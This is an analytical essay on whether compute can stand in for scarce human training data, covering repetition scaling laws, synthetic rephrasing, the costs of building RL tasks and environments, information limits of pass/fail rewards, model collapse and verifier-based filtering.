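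The 2023 formula for repetition is the special case in which Q is the same for every model and dataset. Qin and colleagues found that letting Q vary fits better. They write Q as K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ. For repetition, ρ and σ are both about −0.4, so model size almost cancels and Q is roughly proportional to D^−0.42. For paraphrases, Q falls much faster, as D^−1.52, and larger models gain slightly more from a given amount of text. This agrees with the megadocs result that stronger students gained more from the same 200 million tokens.

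The next table shows the ceiling Q that the formula gives at 20 tokens per parameter. The experiments cover only the first two rows, and the rest are extrapolations.

| Human text (tokens) | Model size (parameters) | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 million | 11 times the text | 18 times |
| 10 billion | 500 million | 4.3 times | 0.9 times |
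| 60 billion | 3 billion | 2.1 times | 0.09 times |
| 1 trillion | 50 billion | 0.65 times | 0.002 times |
| 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 0.1 times | about 0 |

Qin and colleagues draw similar conclusions from their own extrapolation. They estimate that the old advice to train for four epochs holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, and that paraphrasing becomes ineffective from about 7 billion parameters.

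SynPro's results are a partial check on the formula. Compared with a single pass, repetition stretched the human text 8.3 times for the smallest model, 7.0 times for the middle one and 5.5 times for the largest, as the text grew from 0.8 billion to 4 billion tokens. The formula puts the ceilings at about 13, 9 and 7, so the levels don't match but the decline is similar. On the same measure, SynPro's own method stretched the text 43, 26 and 18 times. For the 400-million-parameter model alone, however, SynPro's stretch rose from 25 to 56 as the human text grew from 0.4 billion to 1.2 billion tokens. This is weak evidence against the formula, because the figure is based on benchmark accuracy, where small gains convert to very many tokens.

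The formula also can't predict the rise in loss that Kim and colleagues saw with too many epochs. Qin and colleagues mention concurrent work by Lovelace and colleagues that adds an overfitting penalty to account for this rise. A 2026 paper by Hamidieh and colleagues predicts performance from the mix of data types and allows some types to help more together than separately. The formula above includes neither effect, so it can't explain why 30% rephrased text beats both 0% and 100%.

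### Is the exchange rate constant?

The table compares the results. The baseline for the first five rows is a 300-million-parameter model trained with strong weight decay on 16 passes over 200 million tokens. For SynPro, the baseline is a model trained on repeated data until it stops improving. The compute figures come from published token counts and model sizes for the first five rows, and from GPU-hours for SynPro. The last column is the square root of the compute, which is roughly how far the data must stretch to keep up with the Chinchilla rule.

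| Method | Compute (baseline = 1) | Stretch (baseline = 1) | Stretch needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One larger model (1.4 billion parameters) | 2.3 | about 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 32 rewrites per document | 14 | 1.48 | 3.8 |
| Ensemble of five 1.4-billion models | 23 | about 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 32 rationales per document | 26 | 1.80 | 5.1 |
| 32 rewrites, joined | 30 | 1.64 | 5.5 |
| SynPro, 400 million parameters | 6.0 | 5.2 (accuracy) | 2.4 |
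| SynPro, 1.1 billion parameters | 1.8 | 3.7 (accuracy), about 1.5 (loss) | 1.3 |

The compute estimates for rewrites and rationales include only the tokens the generator writes. If the generator also had to reread the whole document for each rationale, rationales would take about 44 times the baseline compute.

The table shows that the amount of human text each extra unit of compute can replace is not constant. In the first row, extra compute equal to the baseline run adds the equivalent of about a quarter of the human text. With 32 rewrites, the same amount of extra compute adds less than 4%. Some of that difference is between methods, but the rate also worsens within a single method. Under the formula from Qin and colleagues, the next token added after r extra passes is worth e^(−r/Q) fresh ones. For 10 billion tokens of human text, Q is 4.3, so getting a fresh token's worth of signal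 takes about ten times the training compute after ten extra passes and about a hundred times after twenty.

SynPro is the exception. It kept up with the Chinchilla rule at both sizes, though only narrowly at 1.1 billion parameters when judged by loss. Its baseline may be weak, because the published training settings don't mention weight decay, and Kim and colleagues roughly doubled the value of repeated text by tuning it, without any synthetic data. SynPro still shows that the ceiling depends on the method. The full method closed 79% of the gap between repeated and fresh text, compared with 39% for a version that used the same generator and the same two kinds of rewriting but no RL training. The ceilings that Qin and colleagues found for paraphrasing apply to a fixed 1.7-billion-parameter generator and don't establish limits on every way of making data.

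### From small models to the frontier

The largest stock of human text in these capped experiments was 30 billion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that usable web text totals roughly 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens, before counting any repetition. Extending the results to the frontier therefore requires extrapolating by a factor of several thousand, and two fitted laws give different answers.

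Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The curves for their three recipes had nearly the same exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and levelled off at nearly the same loss (1.89 to 1.96). If the exponents and these final losses are equal, the stretch from regularisation and ensembling is the same at every scale, about fivefold in the limit. This conclusion rests on four amounts of text spanning a factor of eight, and some of the points are extrapolations to infinitely large models.

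The formula from Qin and colleagues implies that the benefit shrinks as the stock of text grows, and that at 100 trillion tokens repetition would add only about a tenth. The two laws measure different things, since one compares better recipes with ordinary repetition and the other compares repetition with fresh text. But it is hard to see how more compute could always be worth five times the text if a second reading were worth almost nothing. I trust the formula's direction more than its numbers, because it covers a wider range of text and SynPro's repetition runs show a similar decline.

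The difference affects estimates of when text runs out. The estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens already assumes that repeated training can stretch the stock up to fivefold. If the usable text is 100 trillion tokens and repetition adds only a tenth, the effective stock is 110 trillion. The largest training run it could support under the Chinchilla rule would then be about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a seventh of the earlier figure.

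At fourfold annual growth in compute, the Chinchilla rule requires text to double every year, so stretching the text by a factor of s postpones the shortage by log₂ s years. A stretch of 1.5 postpones it by about seven months, and the fivefold limit from Kim and colleagues by a little over two years. These figures don't subtract the compute used for stretching. To postpone the shortage indefinitely, a developer would need a method whose stretch keeps doubling every year. SynPro's three rounds were too few to show whether repeated generation can do that, and the other methods here all level off.

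## What does compute buy when the data are tasks and practice environments?

Training a model repeatedly on the same text, or on rewrites of it, yields smaller gains each time. In RL, a developer with enough chips can always generate more attempts, but tasks with reliable checks are scarce. Data for RL therefore reduces to a compute cost only if compute can also produce those tasks.

Each task has three prices, which published figures often run together:

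- Building is the cost of writing the task, the check and the environment the model practises in. The developer pays it once.
- Attempting is the cost of running the model on the task, often many times.
- Learning is the cost of updating the weights on those attempts.

Building and attempting are generation compute, apart from any human work, and learning is training compute.

### DeepSeek's accounts

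*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the costs of the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from its existing base model, DeepSeek-V3, using only RL. It then used R1-Zero's output in training R1.

| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

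Supervised fine-tuning means training on worked examples rather than scored attempts. Creating those examples took 3.4% of the total, but generation's full share was larger because the RL line includes generating all of R1-Zero's attempts.

DeepSeek does not split the RL line, but its settings allow a rough estimate. Each of 10,400 training steps used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts, so each attempt took 68 GPU-seconds, or about four cents. The model uses 37 billion active parameters, so if an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, learning from it would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is nine seconds of an H800's time at 25% utilisation. The other 59 seconds would have gone to generating, checking and waiting. When a model trains on its own output, generation takes a third as many FLOP as learning, but here generating, checking and waiting together probably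 took six or seven times as much chip time as learning.

The settings also capped R1-Zero's attempts at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, so the run generated at most 210 billion tokens, and about 50 billion at the assumed average length. Epoch AI's estimate of trillions looks too high for this run. The run still used compute to generate thousands of tokens for each human-written one.

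People wrote most of the problems. DeepSeek collected 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them generated by a program. It left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. It had only 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real software projects, and attributed R1's weaker results in software engineering to the small amount of RL data for such work.

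Those lists come to 80,000 to 90,000 reasoning problems, although DeepSeek's statement that R1-Zero made 1.6 passes over its data implies about 208,000. The RL run used only $1 to $2.50 of compute per problem, depending on which count is right.

Extra attempts at a problem are useful only if the results vary. DeepSeek's algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for its group of 16, then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time. A developer therefore needs tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and has to replace them as the model improves.

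### What it costs to build an environment

Several groups automated the building of practice environments in 2026. *ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a pipeline that makes simulated online services, such as shops and travel sites, for models to practise on. One AI agent looks up real services and their documentation and drafts a design. Another writes the database and the code. A third tests the result and sends error reports back until the environment passes or the budget runs out. The pipeline then writes realistic user requests, has a model solve each one several times, and keeps the best solution as a reference for scoring later attempts.

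They built 85 environments with 842 tools, then generated 2,575 conversations in them, 1,622 for supervised fine-tuning and 953 for RL. They report the following costs per item:

| Item | Tokens read and written | GPU time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 223,000 | 3 minutes | 92.9% |
| Conversation for fine-tuning | 312,000 | 6 minutes | 85.4% |
| Conversation for RL | 214,000 | 3 minutes | 88.2% |

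An environment takes about as many tokens as one conversation and is used for 30, so it adds few tokens to each. Failed tries also add little, because at these success rates a developer needs 8% to 17% more tries than successes. By contrast, the filter for the search agents in *KARL* kept as few as one question in eleven.

Xu and colleagues also estimate that generating 1,000 conversations took about 20 GPU-hours, compared with 10 for fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model and 20 for its RL. By those figures, all the building took about 56 GPU-hours and all the training took 30, a ratio of 1.9.

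The figures don't quite fit together. At six minutes per conversation, a thousand conversations would take 100 hours, which matches the published figure only if about five ran at once. The RL figure implies about 370,000 attempts at a fifth of a second each, which is suspiciously fast. If the published hours are elapsed time on a two-GPU machine for building and an eight-GPU machine for training, building took about 107 GPU-hours and training 240, and the ratio falls to 0.45. Neither ratio counts the RL attempts as generation, because the published figures include them in training.

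The gains were modest. The table shows average scores on four tests of tool use for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. EnvScaler and *Agent World Model* (2026) are competing pipelines.

| Training data | Environments | Tasks | Score, 4 billion parameters | Score, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
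| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

EnvFactory's developers ran this comparison, and part of their lead over Agent World Model comes from fine-tuning on worked examples, which Agent World Model's data lacked. With RL alone, EnvFactory's 4-billion-parameter model scored about the same on multi-step tool use as Agent World Model's (41.4 against 40.8), with a sixth as many environments.

Xu and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments. Going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, which they interpreted as a sign of diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would be expected to be smaller even without diminishing returns.

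The price of building varies a great deal with what the environment has to contain:

- *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports 1,118 small applications for training agents that use graphical interfaces, at a total cost of $302, or 27 cents each. About 83% passed the pipeline's own checks. The developers kept the last version of each of the others, so roughly 190 tasks went into training without passing.
- *daVinci-Env* (2026) puts software-engineering environments at $19.66 each, nearly all of it for GPUs. The total of $891,000 implies about 45,000 of them. Its developers used another $576,000 to have an existing model attempt the tasks and to sort them by difficulty.
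- *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured $2.90 to $11.80 per environment across four domains, with software engineering the most expensive.

The daVinci-Env project cost $1.47 million, five times the amount DeepSeek reported for R1. Building environments is cheap for toy applications, but it can cost more than either of the other two items when a task involves real software.

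Every attempt in a practice environment takes GPU time, and the chips may sit idle while the environment responds. *GUI-GENESIS* describes its environments as a one-time cost, after which they can run for millions of training steps at "zero marginal cost", but this is true only of the cost of building them. *SERA* (2026) puts one coding attempt at 0.065 GPU-hours, or 13 cents, on a developer's own chips. When the developer pays an outside company for the model, most of the cost is for reprocessing the conversation so far at each call. An attempt takes about 35 calls, and the reprocessed text adds up to about 749,000 tokens.

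*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* also compares buying more environments with other uses of the same money. More environments gave the largest gain, and would stop doing so only if each cost more than about 3.4 times the highest measured price, or $40. The construction cost in *daVinci-Env* is half that threshold. At current prices, this favours building environments over paying for extra attempts, though environments for harder tasks could easily cost more than $40.

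Checking the environments can take more machine time than training in them. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), automated checking and repair took 18 minutes per web environment, or 150 CPU-hours for 500 of them, plus calls to a language model. Training a small model in them took 3.2 GPU-hours per run. That model did better on outside tests than one trained in the unchecked versions.

Building the data can also cost less than training on them. *R2-Write* (2026) trains models on open-ended writing, where no program can score the result, so a language model wrote the scoring guides and judged the drafts. That cost $133. Training took 620 hours on older A100 chips, so at $1 to $2 an hour, building the data was 10% to 18% of the total cost.

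### One bit per attempt

If developers can build the tasks and environments, the next limit is how much a model can learn from each attempt. Toby Ord describes this problem in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, every token tests the model's prediction. A token can provide up to 16 bits of information at the start and perhaps 3 by the end, when the model already predicts most text well. An RL task with a pass/fail score gives at most one bit of feedback, and only when the attempt is over, however long it was.

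The exact amount depends on p, the probability that the model succeeds:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals one bit when p is 50%. At 1% or 99% it is only 0.08 bits, because the outcome is hardly a surprise.

The table shows calculations for a short and a long attempt. They use 8 FLOP per parameter for each RL token, 6 for each pretraining token, and 3 bits of information per pretraining token.

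| | 1,000-token attempt | 1,000,000-token attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Most the score can reveal | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information in as many tokens of ordinary text | 3,000 bits | 3,000,000 bits |
| Compute per bit, compared with pretraining | 4,000 times | 4 million times |
| The same at a 1% success rate | 50,000 times | 50 million times |

The million-token case is plausible. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote roughly a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

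These are limits on the information available to the model, which may learn much less. They also count every bit equally, although some bits are more valuable than others. As Ord points out, the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth little, while knowing whether a solution works is nearly always useful.

DeepSeek's run is good evidence for that reply. The correctness score can have given R1-Zero at most 5.3 million bits over its 5.3 million attempts, about as much information as 1.8 million tokens of ordinary text, or some fifteen novels. Yet its accuracy on AIME, a difficult school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. Pretraining had probably already supplied the skills, so RL only had to select among them. Selection needs far fewer bits than teaching new skills, but it may not work for a skill the model never shows in any attempt.

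Partial credit is another way to get more from an attempt. EnvFactory scores both how closely the model's actions match a reference solution and whether the database ends in the right state. Training on an equal mixture of the two gave the best result on a test of tool use, 41.4%, and models trained on either part alone did worse. More detailed scores also take more work to build, and EnvFactory's requires a reference solution for every task. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

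A model might also learn from its own corrections. Attempts often contain a mistake, an error message and a repair, a sequence that is rare in finished web pages. R1-Zero's use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold during training, with no human examples of that style to copy. The developer can also save attempts that end correctly and train on every token of them, as DeepSeek did with about 600,000 examples for R1. In a stronger form of this method, AlphaGo Zero's network learned to copy the move preferences found by a search through possible continuations, so each game provided far more training information than its result alone. Language models have no equally reliable search to copy.

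Ord guesses that RL makes models much better at the skills developers choose to train, but brings less of the unplanned improvement in other skills that came with pretraining. If so, each new field would need its own tasks.

Needing a lot of compute per bit would not by itself slow progress year after year. If RL always took 4,000 times as much compute per bit as pretraining, that would be a fixed overhead, like a stable generation ratio. But the compute needed per bit rises with the length of the attempt, and developers are moving to longer tasks.

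The measured returns to RL are also poor, though the evidence is thin. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more RL compute. Epoch AI replied that the main chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis. It also pointed to smaller experiments in which a better RL algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in compute, and it expected more varied tasks to raise that gain too.

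### Expensive attempts and cheap tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that developers should pay far more for each task. All three work at Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The argument starts from the cost of attempting:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

They valued each token at the public price of xAI's Grok 4, since a company that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell their output. They assumed that a developer reuses each task in five training runs, which brings the compute cost per task to $2,400. At that level, saving money on a $100 task makes little sense. Spending another $100 on the task raises the combined cost of task and compute by 4%, and pays off if it makes the training more than 4% more valuable.

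The estimate's figures are less reliable than its logic. Erdil and colleagues took the 64 attempts from DeepSeek's R1 run, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16, which cuts the total to $600. Public prices also include a profit margin, but the total leaves out the compute for learning and for rereading long transcripts. R1-Zero's attempts were much shorter, at perhaps 10,000 tokens, and the compute for each set of 16 cost about 60 cents, so old exam questions suited it. The argument applies to long tasks, where attempts are expensive.

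Erdil and colleagues estimated that transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens in August 2025 and, citing Epoch AI, that their length was growing fivefold a year. Together with Ord's argument, this weakens the claim that data reduces to compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and attempts get five times longer, a fixed share of compute produces a fifth fewer attempts, and therefore pass/fail scores, each year. Reducing the compute needed per token could reverse this, but a developer would then depend on software progress just to keep the number of attempts from falling.

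Erdil and colleagues treat data and compute as complements, as Erdil and Besiroglu had suggested when they proposed adding data to GATE. If that is right, a developer can't make up for poor tasks by running more attempts at them. Each increase in compute makes good tasks more valuable, and spending on tasks has to rise with it. Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would switch from automatically generated tasks to full-time experts who spend months building individual ones.

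EnvFactory supports half of this argument. In its experiments, a small set of carefully tested environments did as well as a much larger one, which suggests that quality matters more than quantity. But AI agents did the testing, so the quality came from compute. The models were also small and their attempts short, whereas Erdil and colleagues' argument concerns the longest tasks that leading models can attempt.

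### How much human work is left

The automated pipelines use little new human labour per task. *Agent World Model* reports 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks from little more than 100 scenario names, with over 85% of its generation steps succeeding on the first attempt. EnvFactory needed no human designs for individual environments, but its developers wrote pages of detailed instructions for its agents, and the agents worked from documentation that people had written for real services.

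R1 took more human work than R1-Zero. To create its first worked examples, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a model rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked all of the model's versions. DeepSeek also collected 7,655 programming-contest problems without public tests. A model wrote candidate tests, and DeepSeek used correct and incorrect contest entries to decide which ones to keep. This filtering was automatic but relied on programs that contestants had written.

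Companies that build tasks for the leading developers describe much heavier use of experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes practice environments for several of these developers. He told Transformer that the work is heavily limited by the availability of human expertise. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to build environments that train models to resist malicious instructions, and he said the number of good ones available to hire is limited. He warned that going too fast produces "slop".

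AI companies' spending on outside data has reached billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer, while they spend tens of billions on compute, so people account for a small share of the cost. If tasks and compute are complements, though, spending on experts would have to grow as fast as spending on chips, which recently grew about fourfold a year for the largest training runs. Finding four times as many specialists every year is much harder than ordering four times as many chips. A company that fell short would have to automate more of the specialists' work or accept worse tasks, and some expert skills may be impossible to turn into tasks with checkable results.

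## Does filtering keep model-made data from degrading?

Checkable tasks matter outside RL too, because checking is the main answer to an objection in principle to all synthetic data. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, processing a dataset cannot add information about the world it came from. With W for the world, D for the human text that trained a generator and S for the text the generator writes,

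I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. More compute doesn't loosen the limit. Neither does random sampling, since random numbers carry no information about the world.

One reply is that the inequality describes what an ideal learner could extract, and real models extract much less. A large number determines its prime factors, but finding them can take a great deal of compute. The rules of chess likewise determine the best move in every position, but AlphaZero still had to play a great many games to learn to play well. Generated data can therefore teach a model things that its training text implied but that the model had not worked out.

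The other reply is that a verifier can add information the generator never had. The inequality assumes that D is the generator's only source of information about the world. If a computer runs each generated program and the developer discards those that fail, the surviving programs also depend on how the computer behaved. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Escaping Collapse* that synthetic data needs some outside signal of this kind to avoid degrading. As in RL, each pass/fail verdict adds at most one bit.

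### Model collapse

Without such a signal, each round of generation and training tends to lose information. This effect is the model collapse that Epoch AI warned about, and *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made it widely known. Models first lose the tails of the distribution, meaning rare facts and unusual phrasings. Later, their output becomes nearly uniform and has little in common with the original data.

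Sampling alone can cause the early stage. If something appears in one document in a million, a generator that has learned that frequency perfectly and writes a million documents will leave it out 37% of the time. When that happens, a model trained only on those documents cannot recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. Training on Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. Each model then read the original text in 64-token blocks and wrote a continuation of each block, and the next model trained on those continuations. Without any original text in the training data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance degraded only slightly.

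The experiment probably overstates the danger to a careful developer. The models were small and nobody filtered the output. The generator also used beam search, which favours the most probable continuations and so discards variety.

### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers normally keep their old data. They trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was synthetic. When each model trained only on the previous model's output, the loss rose steadily, and it rose faster when the models sampled more conservatively. When each model trained on the original stories plus the output of all earlier models, the loss stayed level or fell. With image models, the error still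 rose slowly on accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared from generated faces.

A simple case shows why keeping earlier data helps. Suppose a researcher estimates a country's average height by measuring 1,000 people. The researcher then invents 1,000 heights by sampling around that estimate and calculates a new average from the invented heights alone. The new average has twice the expected squared error of the first. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites the same doubling as a general result for estimates from synthetic data. The table shows the error after more rounds, with the error from the real measurements set to 1.

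| Generation | Only the latest invented data | Only the latest, in growing amounts | All data so far, including the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The last column stays between 1 and π²/6, or about 1.64. Keeping the real data limits the damage and takes almost no compute, but the invented heights add no information to the measurements. A developer who has run out of human text needs synthetic data that improves the model, so avoiding collapse isn't enough.

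*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) gives a more pessimistic proof that, in simplified models, mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview, reports that a share as small as 0.1% can halt progress. The proof assumes that synthetic data comes from a different distribution than real data, so adding more of it does not remove the mismatch. One of the simulations fixed the total at 500 examples, so each synthetic example displaced a real one. A developer with no more real examples to add would be supplementing real data instead of replacing it, but would still be affected if extra data stopped helping beyond some point.

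Later work is less pessimistic about model collapse. *Position* (2025), a paper on what the term should mean, argues that a constant share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid it even as the real share falls to zero, as long as the amount of data grows, even slowly, with the number of rounds. It also constructs cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. Nobody has yet established whether large language models meet the assumptions.

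The evidence from pretraining is mixed. The weak results for model-written textbooks in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* fit what the theory of collapse predicts, even after a single round, but the rephrased web pages showed no degradation. Raw web text also covered a wider range of words than the synthetic sets, and models had a higher loss on words that were common in the tests but rare in their training data, which matches losing the tails of the distribution after one round.

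### Training on checked data

Experiments with verifiers show that filtering can turn degradation into improvement. Amin and colleagues started with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 7,000 school-level maths problems. In each of five rounds, the model attempted every problem eight times and trained on its attempts. In one version it trained on all of them, and in another only on those with the correct final answer. A third version added attempts by the original Gemma model, concentrated on the problems the current model had failed. Amin and colleagues repeated this with 374 short programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of unseen problems each version solved.

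| Training | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Five rounds on all its own attempts | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Five rounds on its correct attempts | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| The same, plus extra attempts at failed problems | 44.6 | 32.8 |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9 | 25.8 |

Filtering determined whether the model lost or gained ability, and training on the filtered attempts improved the model at least as much as training on the human solutions did. The extra attempts came from a model no stronger than the one being trained, so the gain from them came from compute and an answer key, though people had written both the problems and the key.

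Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested filtering over many rounds of training in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They first trained an image generator on 500 images of handwritten digits. In each round, a second model scored the generator's output for realism, and the generator then trained on the best 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for one trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality fell sharply.

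But the verifier in this experiment had trained on all 60,000 images, 120 times as many as the generator, so real data still entered through the filter. When Yi and colleagues used verifiers trained on fewer images, the gains were smaller, and the weakest verifiers led to an early plateau or a decline.

Their theory explains this with a linear model, in which repeated rounds of generating, filtering and retraining pull the estimate towards whatever the verifier treats as true. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the final estimate. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model first improves, because filtering removes random error, and then levels off or gets worse as it takes on the verifier's error. More rounds, and so more compute, can't make the model better than the verifier.

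Filtering can give very good returns when the verifier is accurate. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that measures each answer's error exactly and accepts any answer within a set tolerance. If the generator's answers vary much more widely than the tolerance, halving the tolerance roughly halves the number of accepted answers but cuts the squared error inherited from the generator by a factor of up to sixteen. The initial error shrinks geometrically over repeated rounds.

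Retraining changes little if the generator's answers hardly vary, because the verifier then mostly accepts cases that the model already gets right. A stricter filter can also increase error when developers update only some of a model's weights. In Sheen and Zhou's model of this case, error falls as the tolerance tightens, then rises once too few answers pass.

The amount of data per round also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) used a model as the judge and found that performance improved and then degraded when every round had the same number of samples. Increasing the number each round gave steadier gains. One of its schedules doubled the samples every round, so the tenth round would need 512 times the generation compute of the first.

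### The arithmetic of filtering

How good the filtered data is depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of generated outputs that are good, t the probability that the verifier passes a good one, and f the probability that it passes a bad one. The acceptance rate is pt + (1 − p)f, and the purity of the kept data, meaning the share that is good, is

purity = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one output in ten is good, and the verifier passes 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are good and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 bad ones, 45 pass. The developer keeps 135 items, 67% of which are good. The table varies the other inputs and keeps t, the share of good outputs that pass, at 90%.

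| Good outputs (p) | Bad outputs passed (f) | Share kept | Purity | Outputs generated per good item kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 13.5% | 67% | 11 |
| 10% | 1% | 9.9% | 91% | 11 |
| 1% | 5% | 5.9% | 15% | 111 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.9% | 48% | 111 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 90% | 111 |

Generating more outputs doesn't raise the purity of the filtered data, because the good and bad items that pass increase in the same proportion. Retrying a problem until an output passes doesn't help either, because the first output to pass has the same 67% chance of being good no matter how many attempts it took.

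A better verifier raises purity, because filtering multiplies the odds that an item is good by t/f. If one output in ten is good, the odds are 1 to 9, and a verifier with a t/f of 18 raises them to 2 to 1. Reaching 90% purity takes a t/f of 81 when one output in ten is good, and 891 when one in a hundred is. As tasks get harder and good outputs get rarer, the verifier has to pass a smaller share of the bad ones to keep purity the same.

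The acceptance rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much compute useful synthetic data takes. Keeping 13.5% of outputs raised Epoch AI's generation ratio from about 1 to about 8, but that calculation treated every kept item as useful. If only the good kept items count, the ratio is about 12, and it rises to about 117 when one output in a hundred is good.

How accurate the kept data must be depends on the task. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) proved that a simple classifier with two possible answers and unlimited data becomes perfectly accurate if more than half of the kept labels are right, and learns the reverse of the truth if more than half are wrong.

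Their experiments suggest that the threshold can be lower when there are many ways to be wrong. They trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, and about 20% of its answers were correct to within 1%. Compared with this original model, a new one trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse, while one trained on perfectly filtered answers was nearly twice as accurate. With deliberately imperfect filters, the new model started to beat the original when about 32% of the kept answers were right, according to the formula above.

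More compute can sometimes make a verifier more accurate. Suppose two checks make independent mistakes, and each passes 90% of good outputs (t) and 5% of bad ones (f). Requiring both lowers f to 0.25%. If one output in a hundred is good, purity rises from 15% to 77%. But AI judges that learned from similar text are likely to miss the same errors. If 1% of bad outputs get past every available judge, adding judges can't bring f below 1%, and purity can't rise above about half.

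Filtering can also cut off the tails of the distribution, which it is meant to protect. Yi and colleagues had to select the best images separately for each digit, since the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated. Even so, their verifier tended to reject the forms that were harder to generate. Losing these forms violates the second of Kannegieter's conditions for synthetic data, that the whole collection keep the distribution of the real data. The purity formula doesn't measure whether a collection meets this condition.

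### Is checking easier than producing?

Epoch AI holds that checking an output is often easier than producing it. It applied this principle beyond code partly because it believes language models can evaluate text about as well as human reviewers.

Feng and colleagues tested filtering directly in their eigenvalue experiment, where their model produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was right 60.4% of the time, so using an outside verifier to pick the answer tripled accuracy compared with the model's single best guess. When the model ranked the candidates itself, its top choice was right only 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than the single guess.

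A more capable judge doesn't necessarily solve this. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and used various judges to select the best. A fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than Llama-2, selected them no better than chance. Llama-2's own selection helped, apparently because it favoured examples that were easy to learn from and could draw on more articles than Llama-2 had originally trained on. Selecting by comparison with human-written summaries worked best. The review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models often fail to correct their errors even when shown where they are, and that reflection can reinforce a mistaken belief.

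Epoch AI's principle is mostly about how much work checking takes, but the purity of filtered data depends on how reliable the checking is. Reviewing a paper takes far less work than writing one, and a reviewer who wrongly accepts 5% of bad papers is doing well. But if only one generated paper in a hundred is good, 85% of the papers that reviewer accepts will be bad.

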